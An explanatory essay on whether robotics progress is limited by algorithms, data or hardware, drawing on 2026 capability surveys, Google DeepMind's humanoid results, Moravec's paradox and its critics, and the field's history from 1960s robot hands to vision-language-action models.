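# What limits progress in robotics: algorithms, data or hardware

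## What a robot needs in order to work, and what counts as a bottleneck

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer scripted. An arm in a car factory, for example, welds the same joint thousands of times. Robots that work out their own movements are newer. They are fairly good at *locomotion*, which means walking, running or otherwise moving their own bodies around. They are much worse than people at *manipulation*, which means grasping, moving and using objects, especially when it is *dexterous*, meaning that it needs fine control of fingers and forces. Some researchers blame the algorithms, some the shortage of training data, and some the hardware, including hands, sensors, motors and batteries.

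The disagreement matters for a common forecast that *automated AI researchers* (AI systems that can do the work of a human AI researcher without human help) would become superhuman and then quickly solve robotics. Such systems could invent and test algorithms far faster than people do, but they could not speed up collecting physical data or building better robot bodies by nearly as much. So the forecast depends on whether the bottleneck is algorithms, data or hardware.

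### The body and the policy

*Actuators* move a robot's joints. Each actuator consists of the motor, gears and electronics for one joint, and engineers compare actuators by *torque density*, the turning force each one delivers per kilogram of its own mass. This matters because an arm has to carry its own motors, so a heavy motor at the elbow adds to the load on the shoulder. The hand at the end of the arm may be a plain two-fingered gripper or something closer to a human hand. One five-fingered hand in use at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

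A robot uses sensors to track the positions of its joints and cameras to see its surroundings. Many robots have no sense of touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that touch sensors are worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. A mobile robot also needs a battery. According to Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, the best four-legged robots run for two hours on a charge and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours.

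The *policy* is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. It is usually a neural network that repeatedly takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a small movement. Engineers used to train a new network for each task. The leading companies now start from a *robot foundation model*, a large policy trained on broad data from many tasks and then adapted to particular ones. The most common type is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which builds on a network that can already interpret images and text, and extends it to output movements. Such a network can already recognize a teapot, to use Holson's example, so it does not have to learn geometry while learning to pour. A less common design relies on a *world model*, which is trained to predict what will happen after a given action, often as video. The company 1X derives its robots' movements from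 a world model.

Broad training seems to help. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 physical runs and 47,000 simulated ones, in which an adapted general policy matched or beat single-task policies on nearly every task. However, a general-purpose model does not replace a policy. When the AI company Anthropic had such models operate robot arms, they did far worse controlling the arm directly than working through a VLA. When they supervised the VLA, they lowered its success rate somewhat, although the strongest models helped on tasks the VLA could not do alone.

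### From recorded examples to a folded shirt

A shirt is a *deformable object*, meaning it changes shape when handled, so a robot can't rely on fixed coordinates to grip it. Training usually begins with *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely. The operator, often using virtual reality, folds shirts with the robot's arms hundreds of times. A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the movement the operator commanded at each instant.

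The next step is *imitation learning*, which means training the policy to copy these recordings. Let o be what the sensors recorded at one instant, a the operator's command at that instant, and π(o) the movement that the policy outputs. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network to minimize the average of (π(o) − a)² over all the recordings. This formula measures how closely the policy copies the operator, not whether the shirt gets folded. If the cloth crumples in a way that no operator dealt with, the recordings give the policy little guidance.

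The number of recordings this takes varies a good deal. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot foundation models, collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of the household challenges Holson set. Google DeepMind got a 70% success rate on an easy version of lacing a shoe with 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% on a messy version with 3,000.

The main alternative to copying is *reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy by trial and error to maximize a score. It can take an enormous number of attempts, so developers do much of it in a simulator, where practice can run thousands of times faster than in reality. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains that friction, soft materials and quirks of lighting can make a policy that did well in simulation fail on a physical robot. Roboticists call this loss of performance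 the *sim-to-real gap*. Handling cloth involves all three of these difficulties.

Then somebody has to test the policy. A *trial* is one attempt by the robot at the task, which the tester counts as a success or a failure. After each trial, a person has to crumple the shirt and put it back on the table. The essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that tests of language models need no such resetting.

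Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Shirts with buttons must already be buttoned, and an inside-out T-shirt takes the robot about twenty times as long as it takes a person. A harder test is *transfer*, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence has some evidence of transfer, since one of its models can fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Holson was still wary of the company's demonstrations. He said a different table, different lighting and a different sock might be enough to make one fail, and each step toward generality seems to take about ten times more data.

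### The input with the highest marginal return

Better algorithms, more recordings and a better hand would all help a robot fold more shirts successfully. The *bottleneck* is the input whose improvement would raise robot competence most, given the present state of the others. Economists would call this the input with the highest marginal return. If competence C depends on algorithms A, data D and hardware H, the bottleneck is the input with the largest partial derivative (∂C/∂A, ∂C/∂D or ∂C/∂H) at the current state of robotics. An essential input isn't necessarily the bottleneck. A robot needs hands to fold shirts, but better hands may not be the best thing to work on next.

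These quantities have no common unit. Nobody can say how many hours of recordings equal one better fingertip, so we have to compare improvements by the gain per million dollars, say, or per year of work. Two people can therefore agree about everything a robot does and still name different bottlenecks because they assume different prices. A sharp fall in the price of algorithmic research would change which improvements are cheap, even if the machines stayed the same.

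The bottleneck can also change as a robot improves. Suppose that to fold a shirt, the policy must pick the right place to pinch the cloth, and the fingers must then catch a single layer. The first step depends mostly on how many shirts were in the training data, and the second mostly on the hand. If, to use invented numbers, the choice is right 50% of the time and the pinch works 90% of the time, the robot folds 45% of its shirts. A perfect hand would raise that only to 50%. Enough data to make the choice right 98% of the time would raise it to 88%, and most of the remaining failures would then come from the fingers.

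Something similar has probably happened to robots that mainly move from place to place. Rivière and Denain observe that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation policies became good enough to sell, and battery life is now a large remaining constraint on those robots. Other tasks now have different limits. In a *contact-rich task*, such as inserting a plug, success depends on forces and friction between touching surfaces, so the fingers and their sensors plausibly matter more. Inside a cramped computer case, the robot's bulk gets in the way. Homes are difficult because people keep moving things and buying new ones.

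Data and hands can often partly substitute for each other, although the arithmetic above treats each as useless without the other. Holson had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. A camera close to the fingers shows the rubber and the object giving way, from which the policy can infer the force, and extra demonstrations made up for the missing sense. Conversely, if a fingertip measures slip directly, the policy doesn't have to infer it from pixels, which is hard. Better algorithms can also reduce the need for data. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's pretrained model for running on the robot itself can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. Software can even compensate for broken hardware. A policy from the company SkildAI keeps a robot going with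 a jammed motor or a missing limb.

These substitutions have limits, though it is hard to say where. Physical Intelligence averaged a success rate of about 52% across Holson's challenges, and its robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. Cameras and data replaced touch well enough for a demonstration but not for a product. Nobody has shown how much of the shortfall a sense of touch would remove.

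### Being able to do a job and being worth the money

A robot that can do a job may still not be worth buying. In *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, an online discussion, one participant answered "neither" and named return on investment as the real limit, because people remain far cheaper than robots for many jobs. On this view, generality is worthwhile in software, where new uses outweigh the added complexity, but each extra ability in a machine adds parts and maintenance, so a device built for one job can usually undercut a more general one. Another participant blamed the way employers bundle tasks into jobs. A robot janitor is extremely hard to build, but separate machines can already mop floors and change light bulbs.

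The arithmetic lends this view considerable support. Working 20 hours a day, which Rivière and Denain argue compensates for a robot's slowness, gives it only 2.5 times the hours of a person's eight-hour shift. A humanoid from the company Figure sorted parcels for an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed, so in 20 hours it would do five hours of human work. At a wage of $20 an hour, that work is worth $100 a day. Rivière and Denain put the price of a Figure humanoid at $130,000, so it would have to work every day for about three and a half years to recover its price, not counting repairs.

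The economics are better in the home. A weekly visit from a professional cleaner costs an American household about $175 on average, so a $20,000 robot that did the same work would pay for itself in around two years. No such robot exists at any price. Cost may well be the more immediate limit in warehouses, where robots can already do some of the work, but the limit in homes is that general-purpose robots cannot clean a kitchen.

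Cost also depends on the other inputs. As a reply in the same discussion argued, perfect software would let fairly cheap hardware do all sorts of tasks well, and robots need costly sensors, custom grippers and controlled workplaces partly because the software falls short. A slow robot handles fewer items for its purchase price, and an unreliable one also needs a person to attend to it. Return on investment is best treated as a threshold that robots reach through a combination of competence and price. It doesn't identify which input would get them there at the lowest cost.

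### What robots could do in early 2026

In their February 2026 survey, Rivière and Denain considered only autonomous robots, which act without human control. This excluded the large majority of industrial machines. They chose 14 tasks based on economic relevance, the chance that the skills would carry over to other work, and the amount of evidence available. For each task, they assessed the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not. They then sorted the tasks into five categories.

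| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the needed abilities work in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
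| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in the real world, in a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; maneuvering underwater |

All three navigation tasks (the two pilots and the underwater work) had moved beyond the laboratory. Of the eleven object-handling tasks, only picking and placing had reached commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage pods at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse machines of this sort succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, in large part because the owner can arrange the warehouse to suit the robot.

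Assembly was far behind. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks of a single type while a person did all the screwing. No robot had attempted to cable a whole PC, although the battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Household results were mixed. Different robots could load a dishwasher or wipe a counter, but none had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish, and the one-armed robot that carried trash out of a building could not tie the bag. Robots did best at laundry when every item was alike. DYNA Robotics' machine folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check.

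Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain considered transfer to new tasks and settings, rather than speed, the main obstacle to deployment, because most demonstrations involve a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. They advised readers to assume no wider ability unless the developers had tested for it.

However, transfer is an ability rather than an input, and robots could lack it because they have too few recordings, because their algorithms generalize poorly from those recordings, or because their hands and sensors cannot register the differences between objects. The Epoch AI finding is consistent with all three explanations. The survey also relies on companies' own videos and figures, which probably make the robots look better than they are. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a much worse result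 from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, in which humanoids failed at roughly 88% of household tasks.

### Google DeepMind's robots in the second half of 2026

Some of the February evidence is already out of date. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that can control a whole humanoid, including its legs, and can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with the 22-degree-of-freedom hand. On November 10 the company released its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks. It reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the type of task, and movements 20% to 30% faster.

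The single-task results in 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, vary more than those averages suggest. Success rose from 0 to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 5% to 100% at serving pastries with tongs, from 0 to 70% at untying a ribbon bow, from 0 to 62% at hanging up a cardigan, and from 0 to 40% at folding trousers. These are big gains in one generation, but the robot still fails at folding trousers more often than it succeeds.

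Google DeepMind also tested the model on factory production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, working with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo 2 humanoid. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), one model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of a bin in the order the line needed them and placed them in a sorted container. It succeeded 96% of the time.

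That is one failure in every 25 attempts, whereas a warehouse picking robot fails once in 100 or perhaps once in 1,000. The comparison is rough because, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) pointed out, Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. More encouragingly, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the model markedly, and that its performance dropped only slightly when it moved to the real production line.

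Part of the training came from Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model. It used images of a real scene to build a simulated copy, then generated thousands of variations for the robot to practice in, alongside the human demonstrations. It also reviewed videos of failed attempts, proposed causes, and tested fixes in simulation and on physical robots, so an AI system already does some of the work of robotics research. The partners still collect physical data, though. In July, Apptronik opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin where its robots gather real-world training data for its work with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*).

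Commercial use of humanoid robots is still mostly at the planning stage. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over four years and pay for them as a service, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (November 2026). A profitable rollout on that schedule would refute the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

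## Moravec's paradox: why easy movements are hard for machines

Most adults can fold trousers without thinking, while Google DeepMind's latest robot model still fails at it more often than it succeeds. Yet most adults find chess hard, and computers mastered it decades ago. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had remarked in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." He thought people notice simple mental processes that work badly more than complex ones that work flawlessly. If so, how hard a task feels is a poor guide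 to how much work the brain is doing.

Moravec was generalizing from the field's experience, which he described in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess as well as the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

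### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec attributes the paradox to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, and natural selection favored those that did it well, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at these tasks. He estimates that abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it.

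Perception and movement are mostly unconscious, and people share them with most animals, so nobody regards them as achievements. Reasoning feels difficult because people are bad at it, and Moravec's example was arithmetic. By 1873 William Shanks had spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, and he got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

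Moravec also thought that reasoning works only because older, unconscious knowledge of the physical world supports it. In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), he expected research on roving vehicles to lead directly to human-level machines, because nearly all the systems with anything like intelligence that evolution has produced are large animals that move around.

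### How much computing power a brain needs

Moravec tried to measure the gap in operations per second. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it was the best understood major circuit in the nervous system and computer vision programs already did a similar job. He posted a later version of the calculation as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. The retina has about a million output fibers, each of which signals an edge or a motion in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. To match the retina, a computer therefore needs

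1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the retina's estimated 1 billion instructions per second by that ratio gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

The calculation for *Mind Children* had given a lower figure, 10 trillion instructions per second. Moravec explained the change in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004): he had first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This debatable choice of measure changes the estimate by a factor of ten. Both estimates also assume that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the visual system. Moravec thought this seemed to be the case, though he conceded in *Ripples and Puddles* that most of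 the brain remains mysterious. Even by the lower estimate, the computers that roboticists used until about 1990, which ran a million instructions per second, were ten million times too slow.

Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030. *Mind Children* forecast that machines would match humans within 40 years, by 2028. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. *The Universal Robot* has the most detailed timetable.

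| Period | What Moravec expected of robots |
|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Handling most objects, cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals, with a separate program for each job |
| 2010–2020 | Adjusting their own behavior through built-in signals of success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | Rehearsing a task many times in a simulation of their surroundings before doing it |
| 2030–2040 | Combining these skills with superhuman reasoning programs |

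Moravec predicted the methods fairly well. Reinforcement learning resembles his second generation, and Google DeepMind's simulated copies of real scenes resemble his third. But he expected the abilities much too early. He thought the first generation would need a billion operations per second, and *Rise of the Robots* reports that high-end desktop computers reached that speed around the turn of the century. Robots that could cook did not follow, and in early 2026 Rivière and Denain still placed cooking simple meals at the early research stage. Either he underestimated the computing power these jobs require, or something else was missing too.

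### What the paradox implies about the bottleneck

Moravec thought that what robots lacked most was computing power. His doctoral adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec was less worried about robot hands. In 1991 he praised a three-fingered hand at MIT that could hold bolts and eggs and manipulate a string, and he took the slowness of such systems as a sign that robots needed computers a thousand times as powerful.

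The evolutionary explanation doesn't settle this disagreement, because it fits each of the main diagnoses. Someone who blames algorithms can point to the efficient circuits that evolution produced. Someone who blames data can cite *Mind Children*, where Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as encoding a billion years of experience, which sounds a lot like training data. Someone who blames hardware can point out that natural selection was improving hands, skin and muscles over the same period. Because brains, bodies and senses evolved together, the part that robots lack most can't be inferred from the age of the whole system.

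Another gap in the argument is that a skill that took evolution a long time to develop need not take engineers a long time. Birds' wings also have a long evolutionary history, but people built aircraft without repeating it.

### Plentiful text and scarce records of movement

A rival explanation points to a lack of training data rather than to the brain. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) attributes the success of language models to the huge stock of articles and books online, and says that robots have no real equivalent. There is no comparable record, for example, of the forces in people's fingers as they button a shirt.

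The two explanations are partly linked, since people rarely write down what they do unconsciously. Vision helps separate them because it is an ancient ability that is well recorded, in plentiful photographs. Machines became dramatically better at recognizing objects around 2012 and 2013 thanks to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. If evolutionary age made an ability hard for machines, recognizing objects should have stayed hard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses this example in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He adds that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but progress had to wait for graphics processors. The example is therefore evidence against using evolutionary age to judge what is hard for machines, but it supports Moravec's belief that computers were too slow.

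Neither explanation easily accounts for walking. Animals had legs long before they had fingers, so walking should be the harder problem if difficulty depends on evolutionary age. Yet by 2024, according to Popular Science, robots could run, jump and do the splits but still struggled to fold laundry or stack blocks. Walking robots also had no vast library of human recordings to copy, and much of their practice came from simulators. The data explanation fits this only if "data" includes simulated experience, in which case handling objects is hard partly because simulators reproduce it badly.

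Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, divides the difficulty into perception, control and physics. Cameras are less reliable than eyes, and they can get out of sync with the arm, causing the robot to drop things. To illustrate the physics, he describes a robot that pushes a bottle across a table with the same force and motion every time. The bottle stops in a slightly different place on each attempt, partly because of microscopic bumps in the table. No set of recordings would let a robot predict exactly where the bottle will stop, so it has to correct the movement as it goes, which takes good sensing and quick control as well as experience. A walking robot also meets unpredictable surfaces, but it can probably tolerate larger errors and fix them with its next step.

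### Visual questions that people find easy

Perception is still a problem for machines. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

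These results probably exaggerate the contrast between people and machines. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. The exam is good at finding weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are among all the tasks people find easy.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent failures. Some examples in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) are close to what a robot needs to know. Three leading models were shown a photograph of horses pulling a plough, and on all three attempts they answered that the chains hung slack, when they were taut and bearing the load. The same models all answered that two more books would not fit on a shelf with visible gaps. A VLA built on such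 a model could easily inherit these mistakes.

However, people don't outperform models at every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial judgments, including whether objects lie within a certain distance of each other. People answered 71.3% of these distance questions correctly, compared with 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 80.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but it doesn't fit well with a general rule that perception is easy for people and hard for machines. The models seem to be better at estimating distances than at noticing whether a chain is tight.

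### Is the paradox a selection effect?

Doubts about the generalization predate *Mind Children*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moravec's paradox*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote in 1983 that a "myth" had arisen in the field that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that abilities shared with animals, such as recognition, were very difficult. A more recent essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributes the paradox to people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

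Narayanan develops the objection furthest. A proper test of the paradox would rate a sample of all tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other, which he says nobody has done. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and computers, so nobody discusses them. Predicting stock prices and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both, and few serious researchers work on them. Leaving out these two groups leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so a negative correlation appears automatically.

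This is a strong objection to treating the paradox as a law about all tasks. The best reply is to defend the narrower claim that the effort people feel is a poor measure of the computation a task requires. The retina calculation supports that claim without relying on a sample of tasks. People see edges without effort, yet a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to keep up, and far fewer to do a long multiplication that would tire a person. Selective memory also does not fully explain robots' trouble with household objects. The object-handling tasks in Rivière and Denain's survey were not a random sample either, but they cover much of the work that people want robots to do, and nearly all of them are still short of commercial use.

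Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for AI. He argues that early successes came in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. In January 2026 he considered reasoning that could replace experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research "still very much unsolved". That judgment now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers.

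But mathematics fits another of his suggestions, that AI improves most where it can get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whereas a robot usually has to handle a real shirt before anyone knows whether its method works. This would explain why AI is better at proving theorems than robots are at doing laundry, without appealing to evolution. It would also mean that the gap could close quickly if robots got a quick and accurate way to check their attempts. Narayanan therefore calls it "false comfort" to assume that progress in robotics must be slow because movement is inherently hard. People also used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, but they stopped after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013.

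## How roboticists' explanations have changed since the 1960s

Moravec blamed slow computers, but Ernst, one of the first people to connect a computer to a robot hand, was more concerned with what the computer should do. *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (Ernst, 1961) describes a hand that he designed for his doctorate at MIT and controlled with the TX-0, an early transistorized computer. Computers usually needed a person to connect them to the physical world, and Ernst wanted the program to do that person's job. Once someone gave the hand a goal, the program had to perceive its surroundings, make sense of them and choose a reasonable action. Ernst relied on pattern recognition and on simulating "awareness and understanding" rather than on numerical calculation.

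Others at MIT worked on robots' bodies. In 1963, Kappl's *A sense of touch for a mechanical hand* addressed the lack of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks still considers this a central obstacle. *Proposal to Arpa for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development*, a 1970s MIT request for military research money, describes work on a new mechanical arm. Stanford was to get two copies and the University of Illinois planned to get one, so that the laboratories could use compatible equipment.

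Over the following decades, much of the field concentrated on mathematical models. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, when ICRA, a leading robotics conference, first met about 40 years ago, roboticists shared a vision of robots that combined such models with advanced computation. Engineers described the geometry of the robot and its surroundings, wrote equations for the forces between them, and used a computer to calculate the movement.

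Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) gives the example of an arm that writes on a whiteboard without crushing the marker. The programmer makes the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target:

force = k × (target position − actual position) − b × velocity

Here k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and b is the strength of the shock absorber. The programmer chooses a low stiffness toward the board and a high stiffness along its surface. Suppose the target is one centimeter behind the board's surface. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter, the marker presses with 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. With 10,000 newtons per meter, it would press with 100 newtons and probably ruin the tip.

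Roboticists have known this method for more than 40 years. But Scott Kuindersma, who spent many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that such approaches require a lot of knowledge about the robot, its environment and the task. An engineer can supply that knowledge for one station in a factory, but not for every object in a home.

### Why robots stopped falling over

In 2015 the world's most advanced humanoid robots competed in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. They fell often and struggled with stairs and doors. A version of Boston Dynamics' Atlas took second place, walking slowly and haltingly.

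Engineers controlled these robots with simplified physics, often treating the robot as a linear inverted pendulum, which is a weight balanced at a fixed height on a massless leg. If the weight is at height h and a horizontal distance x from the foot, it accelerates away from the foot at gx/h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of one meter, a ten-centimeter lean produces an acceleration of about one meter per second squared, which increases as the robot tips further. The controller has to place the other foot before the lean becomes too large. The formula is quick to compute, but it leaves out the swinging arms, the weight of the legs and how slippery the floor is.

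From 2016 roboticists began to replace heavy hydraulic machinery with small electric actuators, which Sangbae Kim of MIT had pioneered in his Cheetah robots. These actuators give a little on impact, so the robot survives a fall. In the same few years, fast graphics processors let researchers run huge numbers of simulations of a humanoid's body. Researchers used reinforcement learning in these simulations to train a policy that handles balance, coordination and collisions together. Kuindersma says roboticists no longer need the pendulum model.

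Kim thinks the motors mattered most. He says reinforcement learning solved much of the walking problem, "but the hardware was the enabler." People had tried reinforcement learning before, he told Quanta Magazine, but a robot with conventional motors broke whenever the policy made a mistake.

Robots with good bodies but no learning offer one way to test these explanations. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake described passive machines with knees, a torso and swinging arms that walk down a ramp after a gentle push. The shape of their bodies produces a natural walk without any control policy, but they can't climb back up the ramp.

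Other researchers used learning and simulation but had no working robot. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team at the AI company OpenAI, complained in a 2021 Weights & Biases interview, *What could make AI conscious?*, that people had been making humanoids walk in simulation for years but "none of it works in reality". He may have been exaggerating, and an inaccurate simulator could cause such failures as easily as a fragile motor. Still, his remark suggests that the learning algorithm was not solely responsible for success where robots did work.

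Four-legged robots complicate Kim's account. Boston Dynamics' Spot was already trotting up stairs and recovering from kicks in 2015, before the change in motors began. Four legs are more stable than two, so older methods may have been good enough for Spot but not for a humanoid.

The ingredients also made one another more useful. The force from Kim's actuators is nearly proportional to the electric current, so the motor also works as a force sensor, and a simulator can probably predict its behavior better. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, describes the method as choosing this kind of motor, letting a neural network practice a million times in simulation, and then putting the network on the robot.

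No single advance explains why robots can now walk, but Kim is plausibly right about the order in which the advances mattered. While every fall could wreck the robot, a better learning algorithm helped little. Once robots could survive falls, better algorithms and simulation helped much more. Work on walking isn't finished, however. When Quanta Magazine asked in 2026 whether Digit and Atlas could handle any set of stairs or any doorway, Hurst answered "Not reliably" and Kuindersma said he didn't think the problem was totally solved.

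### Learning to use hands by practice

Google also tried to improve robot hands through practice, but on physical robots. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at the company reported that up to 14 robot arms, which became known as the arm farm, had made more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects over about two months. A neural network learned from the results to predict which grasps would succeed. That works out to one or two thousand attempts per arm per day to learn a single skill.

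The farm later closed. During a round of cost-cutting in early 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, also closed Everyday Robots, a division whose mobile robots Google's researchers had used. That decision suggests that physical practice was expensive for what it produced, but a budget cut is poor evidence that the method had failed.

OpenAI relied more on simulation. Its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, but the company shut down its robotics program in October 2020, according to *Bye Bye Bots*. Explaining the decision in the Weights & Biases interview, Zaremba said his team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data the robots generated themselves. Meanwhile, OpenAI's language models were benefiting from pre-training, in which a network first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and can then do many tasks with little or no further training.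 Zaremba thought pre-training made "IQ points" 100 times cheaper, and robotics had no comparable data to pre-train on.

He also thought robots would need powerful video models, which take orders of magnitude more computing power than text models and would be hard to run in real time. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several at once. But he believed in his team's approach, and said that a company devoted to robotics would probably have continued. The closure is therefore better evidence that robotics was a slow route to OpenAI's goal, artificial general intelligence, than that robotics had stalled. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) suggested that work on general AI could eventually help robots, because a system that understood video games and camera footage might quickly learn to operate a robot.

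### Pre-trained models and cheaper recordings

Google's SayCan system used a large language model to choose which of a robot's skills to run next. According to It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist who used to favor planning methods, SayCan "barely worked". The skills succeeded only in certain contexts, and the robot could drive only to locations programmers had entered in advance. The language model could suggest a sensible next step but couldn't improve the robot's ability to carry it out.

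In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models (VLAs), which combined perception, planning and control in one network. Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, told Quanta Magazine that a robot can now respond to "I'm thirsty" by working out that it should find a drink and pick it up. Previously, programmers had to write out those steps.

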